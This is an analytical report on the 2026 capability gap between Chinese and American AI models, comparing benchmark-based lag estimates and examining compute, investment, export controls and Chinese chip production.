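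A percentage of a rating is hard to interpret because the zero point of such scales is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the percentage would shrink even though the models hadn't changed. The difference in points is more informative. If the leading model had a rating of 1,500, a gap of 2.7 percent would be about 40 points, and on a chess-style scale people would prefer the leader's answer about 56 percent of the time.

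This advantage is small, and it reflects the judgments of people who mostly ask everyday questions. It doesn't contradict CAISI's result, since two models can please users equally on ordinary requests and still differ greatly on tasks that only one can do.

Kimi K3 did better still on Arena, where it placed above Claude Opus 4.8 in the general text ranking in July 2026. Axios reported that it also beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in front-end web development tests.

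Other published percentages use different scales, so they can't be combined with each other or with Stanford's into one series. Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial news company's research arm, put the gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the preceding year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily reported a gap of about 3 percent, also as a record low. Combining these figures with Stanford's would wrongly show the gap more than doubling between March and June and then halving by October. Of these figures, only Bloomberg Intelligence's own sequence is evidence that the gap was narrowing.

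### Raschka's estimate for December 2026

The most recent estimate of the gap is also among the smallest. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which scores old and new models on the same scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day when a publicly available closed model had a score at least as high.

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. The leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the closed models, so China's best open-weight model was about three months ahead of America's.

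The three-month figure depends on the date to which the lag is counted. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. It was 52 days on 23 October, when the model became available to customers through Moonshot's own service, as Willison (2026) noted that day in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The lag has grown since then because, as on Epoch AI's index, it increases until a better Chinese model appears.

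Kimi K3.1 Pro comes even closer to the top on another index from the same firm, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which the firm revises as tests change. It scored 55 in October. Three leading American models scored 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, according to Willison. No earlier open-weight model had come so close to the top.

### The estimates together

| Period or date | Source | Models | Method | Estimate |
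|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 – December 2025 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American model each day | ECI, one-point tolerance | 7 months on average; range 4–14 |
| January – August 2026 | Calculated from scores by Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best Western model each day | ECI, one-point tolerance | 6 months on average; range 4.4–7.7 |
| January – May 2026 | Edwards and Emberson | Best open-weight and best closed model | ECI with repeated sampling | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule; 8 points |
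| March 2026 | Stanford's AI Index, in Business Today | Anthropic's top model and the best Chinese one | Votes on Arena | 2.7% |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading American models | Nine benchmarks, item response theory | 8 months; 460 points behind GPT-5.5 |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence, in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* | Leading Chinese and American models | Difference in performance scores | 6% |
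| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 and American models | ECI, preliminary score | 4.4–5.3 months; 6.1 by trend lines |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 and American models | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2–1.6 months; 2.9 by trend lines |
| October 2026 | China Daily | Top Chinese and American models | Difference in performance | About 3% |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 93 days, about 3 months |

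The table leaves out one higher figure because it describes a possible future lag. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

### Is there a trend?

The lag shrank sharply in 2024, when Chinese developers passed GPT-4 and then kept up with its successors. The evidence since then is mixed.

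Some repeated measurements show China catching up. Raschka found a lag at weight release of 130 days for DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, 95 days for Kimi K3 in July 2026 and 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro that November. The Decoder reported that UK AISI put the lag of open models at six to ten months at the start of 2025 and later at four to seven. Raschka's figures all date from releases of strong models, when the lag is lowest, so they show that the best Chinese releases have come closer to the frontier, but not that the average lag has fallen.

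Epoch AI's data suggest instead that the gap has widened. An Epoch AI analysis from October 2025 put the average lag of open-weight models at three months, while Edwards and Emberson found a lag of four months for early 2026. The gap between countries has also grown. Applying the one-point rule to the September 2026 scores gives an average lag of about four months for 2025 and about six for the first eight months of 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 benchmarks instead of an index, also finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025.

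Epoch AI recalculates old scores as new results arrive, which complicates the four-month average for 2025. The revisions can be large enough to change the measured size of past gaps. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, gained almost two points between the end of 2025 and September 2026. On the revised scores, DeepSeek's R1 was only about five weeks behind OpenAI's o1 when it came out, although Epoch AI had originally published a minimum gap of four months for the entire period since 2023.

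This weakens the claim that the lag never fell below three months. On the revised scores, the lag was under three months for about eight weeks after R1's release and for about a month after DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025. It stayed above three months from July 2025 until the data end in August 2026.

Forecasts based on short trends have also been unreliable. In *Prediction*, Dborin examined a chart of the open-weight lag on the Artificial Analysis index and predicted that an open model at the frontier would appear on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

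## Why do the measurements disagree?

Estimates of the lag for 2026 range from about six weeks to eight months. Release timing explains part of the spread, but evaluators who assess the same model in the same month also disagree. They use different tests, count different models, and usually leave running costs out of their scores.

### Public and private tests

Anyone can read the questions in a public benchmark, and often the answers too. Copies spread across the web, where developers gather text for pretraining, so a model may learn the answers without learning how to solve the problems. Researchers call this contamination, and it can happen by accident.

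Developers can also train a model for a test without using its questions. They build practice tasks that closely resemble the benchmark and reward the model for solving them, as Cloutier, Kan and colleagues explain in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. The model gets better at such tasks, but its score may rise much more than its usefulness for other work.

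A private test withholds its questions or answers, which prevents most contamination and makes it harder to train towards the test. In one comparison of 17 benchmarks, open models were eight to ten months behind closed ones on the eight private benchmarks and four to six months behind on the nine public ones. The researchers took a series of score levels on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and counted the months between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each level.

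Secrecy may not explain all of that difference. Every benchmark that the researchers classed as reasoning was private, so their data can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of subject matter. People who run private tests also tend to use Chinese models through outside hosting companies, to keep the questions away from the developer, and a faulty installation at the host can lower a model's score.

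CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) allows a cleaner comparison because CAISI ran two tests from the same field, software: the public SWE-Bench Verified and its own unpublished PortBench.

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public), % | PortBench (private), % |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 90 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87 | 61 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81 | 78 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75 | 42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74 | 44 |

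GPT-5.5 leads GLM-5.2 by 6 points on the public test and by 36 on the private one. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but it scored 19 points below Opus 4.8 on PortBench.

The pattern also appears among Western models. Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public test but loses to it by 17 on the private one. One test involves repairing existing software and the other involves rewriting a program in a new language, so some models may just be better at repairs.

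### Artificial Analysis's new index

The largest sudden change in a measured gap came on 27 October 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced version 4.3 of its Intelligence Index with version 5. Tests with private questions or withheld answers now carry 60 percent of the weight. Under version 4.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 3 points behind the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Under version 5, it was 12 points behind (46 against 58), and at least six American models scored higher.

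Artificial Analysis dropped three tests, added two and revised three more in the new version, so the wider gap doesn't by itself show that much of Kimi's earlier score came from training on public tests. If keeping tests private had caused the wider gap, Kimi should do worst on those tests.

*Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis' description of its methods, lists which tests are private and how much each one counts. Combining that list with the published scores shows how much several of the tests add to Opus 5.5's lead.

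| Test | What it tests | Private | Weight, % | Opus 5.5, % | Kimi K3.1 Pro, % | Points added to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond | Expert-level questions | No | 10 | 68 | 37 | 3.1 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific work on a computer | No | 15 | 59 | 34 | 3.8 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software | Yes | 15 | 46 | 28 or less | 2.7 or more |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | Yes | 10 | 61 | 45 | 1.6 |
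| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks typed as computer commands | No | 10 | 67 or less | 67 | None |

The two widest gaps, which together account for almost 7 of the 12 points, are on public tests. Terminal-Bench-Science resembles a private test in one respect: it is new, so developers have had little time to train towards it. The same isn't true of HLE-Diamond, which is a refined version of an older public exam. Kimi also has the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is public. Keeping tests private may have contributed to the change, but it cannot be the whole cause.

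The measurements also disagree partly because the tests differ in difficulty. Artificial Analysis removed many questions that had become too easy. For example, it cut the 30 questions in its physics test that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts. Removing such questions widens the gap between models' scores even if the models haven't changed. Suppose one model solves 80 of 100 questions and another solves 70, a gap of 10 percentage points, and that 40 of the questions are ones both models always solve. Without those 40, the models solve 40 and 30 of the remaining 60, and the gap grows to about 17 points.

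That effect would widen the gaps between models without changing their order. Kimi fell from second place to seventh or lower, so either the new mix of tasks also mattered or Kimi's scores on the discarded tests had been inflated. The published results don't show which, so they are weaker evidence about contamination than CAISI's two software tests.

A gap four times as wide also doesn't mean a lag four times as long. The firm launched its Progress Index the same day, and when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights a week later, the model was only about two months behind on that index.

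### Can an American agency judge Chinese models fairly?

Outsiders cannot check private tests such as PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published. The agency also has a stake in the outcome. In its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, CAISI described itself as a key element in efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". A critic can fairly object that a US agency is judging its own country's rivals with secret questions. Even without falsifying anything, CAISI could produce a misleading result by choosing subjects in which American models are strong.

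CAISI answered part of this objection in its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. It had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well. It also reran GPQA-Diamond, a science exam, and got the same result that DeepSeek had reported. This check matters because a badly configured model can score far below its true ability.

CAISI took similar care with GLM-5.2. It reproduced two of Z.ai's own results and used the company's recommended instructions for mathematics questions. Without those instructions, the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower.

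These replies leave some doubt. Committing to a set of tests in advance prevents CAISI from selecting them after seeing the results, but CAISI still chose the set. Some of DeepSeek's worst results were on long tasks in which the model works through software that CAISI set up. A successful check on GPQA-Diamond, which consists of short exam questions, does not prove that this software suited DeepSeek as well as it suited American models. CAISI itself notes that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its set-up.

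The subjects tested have also varied. CAISI's May evaluation included abstract reasoning, one of DeepSeek V4 Pro's weakest subjects, but its July results for GLM-5.2 did not. CAISI put GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. The estimated lag therefore fell from eight months to six, but the two figures come from different mixtures of tests, so the change doesn't measure Chinese progress alone.

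Outside evidence is the better defence against the charge of bias. Epoch AI, which is not a government body, places DeepSeek V4 Pro close to GPT-5, as CAISI does. Britain's institute, UK AISI, also finds Chinese models months behind on its own hacking tests, though it works with CAISI and so is not a wholly neutral check. CAISI has also published findings that favour Chinese companies, such as its judgement that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release. A claim of deliberate bias is therefore hard to support, but the exact figure of eight months still depends on which subjects CAISI chose to test.

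### Different abilities

Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on a public hacking benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, so secrecy cannot explain its poor result. UK AISI and CAISI also tested it on a simulated attack on a company network, which it completed in one of ten attempts. The best closed models had completed it in six or seven out of ten.

The two institutes called their results preliminary. They could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted, so their estimate of its overall hacking ability comes from one benchmark with 41 tasks. The estimates for other models use more tasks and have smaller margins of error. The institutes also switched off some of the safeguards that customers of American models encounter, so the scores compare what the models can do, which may differ from what the public can get them to do.

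The gap in hacking looks less exceptional when measured in months. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier. Its overall ability matched that of a model about six months older, so by this measure GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than it was overall.

The two ways of measuring give such different impressions because American models had just improved very quickly. According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, made some of the largest jumps since AISI began testing in 2023. Such a jump widens the gap in scores immediately, but the time lag grows only gradually.

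By October the lag had grown. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a version of Epoch AI's index restricted to hacking. It combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, just below GPT-5.5's 162 and well below the 171 of the two leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Mantell and Stewart caution that some models' scores come from only a few tests.

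The next strong Chinese model shortened the lag again. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well in three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, so the lag was about four months, or five counting to the release of the weights. Neither model completed the institute's hardest simulation.

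| Evaluator, 2026 | Chinese model | What the evaluator tested | Approximate lag, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, several benchmarks | 4 |
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | 70 short hacking tasks | 4 |
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | 7 |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | 6–7 |
| UK AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new simulated attacks | 4–5 |

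Even within hacking, whether Chinese models appear to lag depends on the benchmark. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the CyberGym benchmark, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). But GLM-5.3 did worse than Western models on other security and coding benchmarks.

The measured lag may depend as much on the length of a task as on its subject. UK AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on short tasks but almost seven on long ones, where a model has to plan and carry out many steps in order. The institute treats the long-task figure as weaker evidence because it has fewer long-task simulations. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. If models are losing track of the plan, the same weakness should appear in long tasks unrelated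 to hacking.

Researchers at Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from their own jobs, such as designing graphics and drafting short reports. Mantell and Stewart report that closed models did best on well-defined work, including programming and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even with that work. The experiment was small, with one attempt per task.

Cloutier and colleagues noticed a similar discrepancy in their own office, where they preferred Claude Fable 5 for daily work even though Kimi K3 scored higher on the benchmarks they had chosen. They attributed this partly to Anthropic's better software around Fable but mostly to the limits of benchmarks.

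The measured lag is different again in subjects outside programming and hacking. Open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. On Epoch AI's general index, the lag was four months. The furniture test uses only 60 photographs, so it is a much narrower basis for an estimate than the index.

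The language of a test can also affect the results. Artificial Analysis describes its index as primarily English-language and tests other languages separately. A Chinese-built exam on Chinese law or literature might rank the models differently. It would measure an ability missing from the comparison, but the gaps in software and science would remain.

New kinds of task can also reopen a gap that had closed. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three periods and use different benchmarks for each. An updated DeepSeek R1 took 8.5 months to catch up with OpenAI's o1-preview, the first closed reasoning model. In the next period, when the field moved on to agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, the equivalent delay was 4.8 months behind Claude Opus 4.5 and six months behind GPT-5.2. On this account, evaluators will find a large gap if they adopt the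 newest tests early and almost none if they keep using the previous period's tests.

### Unreleased models

All these estimates date a model from its release, although its developer had it earlier. The effect on the lag depends on how long each side waits:

Lag between laboratories = lag between releases + Western delay − Chinese delay

Suppose a Western developer releases a model four months after finishing it, and a Chinese developer releases an equally good model one month after finishing it. If the Chinese release comes five months after the Western one, the Chinese developer finished its model eight months after the Western developer did. The lag between releases would equal the lag between finished models if both developers waited equally long to release.

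Western companies can take months to release a model after training it. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. They assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable. They note that long delays are not new, in reply to readers who might suspect that Chinese developers only seem to be catching up because Anthropic and OpenAI now spend longer on safety testing.

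The two figures support a stronger reply. If the delay before release has fallen by more than three months for Western models and stayed the same for Chinese ones, the gap between the laboratories has narrowed faster than the gap between their releases. But two models are too few to establish this, and the Chinese delay is unknown.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is not the only model with an ambiguous release date. Google DeepMind gave partners access to Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and released it publicly on 13 October. Choosing one date over the other moves an estimate of the lag by about two weeks, which matters much more if the lag is two months than if it is eight.

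### Open weights as a stand-in for China

Many of the figures compare open models with closed ones, not China with the United States. At the end of 2026, the gap between open and closed models is a fairly good proxy for the gap between the two countries, because the best open-weight model is Chinese. It was a worse proxy in earlier years, when Meta was publishing the weights of its Llama models. By Raschka's calculation, Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the closed frontier when Meta released it in July 2024, but that lag was between American companies.

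In the 17-benchmark comparison, leaving out all open models except Chinese ones hardly changes the results from July 2024 onwards, but makes the lag notably longer before then. This helps explain why Epoch AI reported an average lag of three months for open-weight models in October 2025 and seven months for China. The seven-month figure also covers 2023 and early 2024, when China was furthest behind.

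A comparison of open-weight models can also overstate China's lag. If ByteDance, whose models are mostly closed, built the best model in China, the comparison would leave it out.

A delay between launching a model and publishing its weights briefly has the same effect. When Artificial Analysis introduced its new index, Moonshot had not yet released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best models that anyone could download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, both scored 32 and trailed the leader by 26 points. With Kimi included, the gap was 12 points. The 12-point gap described China's position that day, because the 26-point gap covered only models that users could run without depending on a developer's service.

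### Price and speed

Benchmark scores usually don't include what each attempt cost. Developers let customers choose how much effort a model puts into an answer, and more effort takes more computing. On Artificial Analysis's new index, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 at its highest effort setting and costs $10.04 per task. At its lowest setting, it scores 35, which is 11 points below Kimi K3.1 Pro's best result, and costs $0.98. Comparisons between countries usually use each side's best model at full effort, which many customers would not pay for.

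Chinese models can be far cheaper at equal ability. UK AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on tasks that both always solved. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, while Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. The institute calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices, though it ran the Chinese models through other providers.

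DeepSeek's cost advantage varies over time and with the American model used for comparison. In 2025 CAISI found that an American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. In 2026 CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheaper American model of similar ability. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 percent less to 41 percent more. DeepSeek's large cost advantage over Opus 4.5 is therefore partly due to Opus 4.5 being one of the more expensive American models.

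Evaluators usually set limits in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, rather than in money. UK AISI allowed each model 100 million tokens per simulated attack, which cost about $85 for Opus 4.5 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A user could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 attempt. The extra attempts would narrow the gap on tasks where DeepSeek sometimes succeeds and the user can easily recognise a correct result, but not on tasks that DeepSeek can never complete.

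The scores also don't measure speed. The tests in Artificial Analysis's index cover only the finished work, so a model gets the same score whether it takes a minute or an hour. A slower model could match the leader's score and still be a poor substitute when someone is waiting for the answer.

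## How far do chips and money hold Chinese developers back?

In 2026 the best Chinese models were about six months behind the best American ones, but the gap in computing power was much larger. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, counting the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The shortage slows Chinese developers at several points, but they have worked around part of it.

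### How a shortage of chips becomes a lag

The compute that goes into a training run is the product of four quantities:

C = N × s × u × t

- C is the total number of arithmetic operations.
- N is the number of chips.
- s is the peak speed of each chip, in operations per second.
- u is utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice.
- t is the length of the run in seconds.

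A developer with fewer or slower chips must either train for longer or do a smaller run. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), for example, puts the peak speed of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, which means about half that in the more precise 16-bit arithmetic common in training. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, reports that the largest training run of 2025 on public record, for xAI's Grok 4, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If all of Horinger's buildings worked as one machine at 40 percent utilisation, they would need about six months to repeat that run. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times Horinger's capacity and would need about two weeks.

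Few developers would tie up a whole data centre for six months to build a model that might be out of date by the end, so most choose smaller training runs. The largest Chinese run in Luong's comparison, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, took 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, about 3% of Grok 4's total.

Developers also need chips for experiments. Before a large training run, they test new designs and data mixtures in many smaller runs. A laboratory short of compute tests fewer ideas, or tests them at too small a scale to know whether they will work in a large model. It therefore finds some improvements later than its rivals, or waits for them to publish.

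Serving users takes chips too, which is why Moonshot turned away new subscribers after launching Kimi K3. A company that turns customers away has less money to buy more chips and learns less about where its model fails in real work. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. This is partly because chips are scarce, but Chinese developers also charge much less, and Luong notes that Chinese consumers are less willing to pay for software.

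### The gap in compute

Researchers usually compare chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022. As ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, the conversion divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. It ignores memory, software and the links between chips, so it tends to overrate chips that are weak in those areas.

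Estimates of China's share of world compute range from about 5 to 15 percent because they count different things. The figure of 10 percent is based on customs records and estimates of domestic production. An earlier Epoch AI count of large AI chip clusters, from May 2025, gave China 15 percent and the United States about three-quarters, but it missed many clusters. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's data, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

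Counting compute by owner gives the lowest estimate of China's share. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies held just over 5 percent of global AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding illegal imports. Epoch AI estimates that illegal imports supply roughly a third of China's compute, though with a wide margin of error. Including them would raise the share to about 8 percent, close to the estimate from customs records.

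These shares can be turned into a rough time lag. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If American capacity grew at that pace, the United States reached China's current level of compute about 20 months ago. Chinese models trail American ones by about six months, so Chinese developers have made up for more than a year of the compute lag by other means.

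### The gap in money

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, according to Stanford AI Index figures reproduced on the website *US vs China*. This 23-to-1 ratio exaggerates the gap in spending between the two countries.

Figures for private investment include only the money that outside investors put into companies. They leave out the state funds through which China's central and local governments finance chip factories, data centres and start-ups. They also leave out what large companies spend from their own profits, including much of what ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent spend on AI.

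But Google and Meta also spend their own profits, and on a larger scale. Luong cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google together spent at least $350 billion on AI buildings and equipment in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion for China's major cloud providers. Luong's list of Chinese companies leaves out ByteDance. Bank of America had put Chinese spending at $98 billion, which would reduce the ratio of American to Chinese spending from about nine to less than four.

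| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI compute since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | 7 |
| Largest documented training run, 2025 (operations) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 33 |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 |
| Large companies' capital spending, 2025 | At least $350 billion | Under $40 billion, or $98 billion | 4–9 |

Adding the last two rows together would count some spending twice, because investors' money often pays for the same data centres. Even the highest estimate for China leaves a large gap, and Chinese companies cannot freely spend what they have on the best chips.

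### Export controls from 2022 to 2025

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell the fastest AI chips to China, on national security grounds, and restricted sales of the machines that make advanced chips. Earlier measures had mostly targeted individual companies. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) calls the October rules a decisive shift because they directly targeted the computing infrastructure behind frontier AI.

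The first limits applied only to chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia could therefore comply by slowing only the data links. It made the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market. They did arithmetic about as fast as the banned A100 and H100. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 legally on H800s.

In October 2023 the department dropped the test based on links and set limits on processing power alone, which stopped sales of the A800 and H800. It also put two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, on a restricted list. Factories anywhere now need an American licence to supply those designers with chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Since November 2023, sellers have also needed a licence to supply Chinese companies' branches outside China. Guidance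 from May 2026 confirmed this requirement, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

Nvidia then designed the H20, which was much slower at arithmetic than the H100 but had plenty of fast memory. This made it poor for training models but quite good for running finished ones. In April 2025 the US government also required a licence for the H20, which left Nvidia with unsold stock and a charge of several billion dollars. That summer the government agreed to let sales resume in return for a share of the revenue, but by then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip. Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

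### The H200 and the position in late 2026

The next reversal concerned the H200, a much better chip, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and more memory. After meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, in 2025, Donald Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy it. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing each export application instead of presuming it would refuse, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Sellers must show, among other things, that American customers have enough chips and that a third party in the United States has tested the exports. The government also collects a 25 percent tariff when the chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan.

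Licences led to few deliveries. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described a growing group of licensed buyers who had received almost nothing. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent got their first H200 chips in August. Each company's American licence covered up to about 100,000 chips, but it had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

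By November the Chinese government was the main obstacle. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because it would not approve large imports, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping the chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

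The estimate of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong may be too high. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October, which would be only $4,000 per chip, far below any plausible price. Few of the chips had shipped before August, so sales in earlier quarters can't explain the gap. The other possible explanation is that Nvidia had not yet counted most of the chips as sales.

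If the estimate is right, Beijing was keeping out a stockpile equal to about two-thirds of what Huawei was expected to produce in 2026, measured in H100-equivalents. Part of China's shortage therefore comes from its own government's choice to reduce dependence on American technology.

### Rented capacity abroad

A Chinese developer can also use American chips without importing them, for example by renting time on a data centre in Malaysia and sending its data and programs there over the internet. Controls on shipping chips did not stop this, because the chips never enter China. National shares of compute don't include this use either, because they count a chip by where it is or who owns it. Chinese developers can therefore use more compute than the 10 percent counted as China's.

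In November 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), issued a rule to bring remote access to rented chips into line with the controls on shipments. Data centres abroad that serve companies from China and other restricted countries must now identify who uses their chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Sellers also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that chips will be passed on.

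The rule's stated aim is to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models on American chips. Companies with sales already under way have 90 days to obtain licences (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), so any effect on Chinese models will come in 2027 at the earliest. China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and promised "necessary measures" in response (Xinhua, 2026, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*).

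### Chinese chips

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend. Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and Biren also make them. Epoch AI compared Huawei with Nvidia in September 2026.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips produced in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| The same output in H100-equivalents | 0.88 million | 23 million |
| Model compared | Ascend 950DT | B300 |
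| Peak speed in 4-bit arithmetic (10¹⁵ operations per second) | 2 | 13.5 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4 | 8 |
| Approximate price | $20,000 | $40,000 |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each is much less powerful, so the total computing power it produces is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's margins of error most favorable to Huawei, the share would be 6 percent.

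The Ascend chips look better on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data from its memory. The two chips in the table offer equal bandwidth per dollar. Bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic when a model generates an answer, so Huawei lags less in running models than in training them.

#### Manufacturing

Huawei depends on SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer. Export controls keep the best lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China, so SMIC uses older machines that need several passes to print the finest patterns. This slows production and raises costs. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. Taiwan's TSMC, which makes almost all the leading AI chips, fits about 224 million into the same area for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

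Larger chips could make up for some of this, but a larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect. Huawei used smaller pieces in the Ascend 950, which has two of about 400 square millimetres each, while its predecessor had two of about 665. Epoch AI thinks Huawei wanted fewer faulty chips because it can no longer rely on silicon from TSMC.

#### Memory

High-bandwidth memory was the tighter limit in 2026. AI chips need it to keep their processors supplied with data, and it is difficult to make because manufacturers have to stack memory chips. South Korean companies supplied much of what Huawei used. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks before American controls on this memory took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

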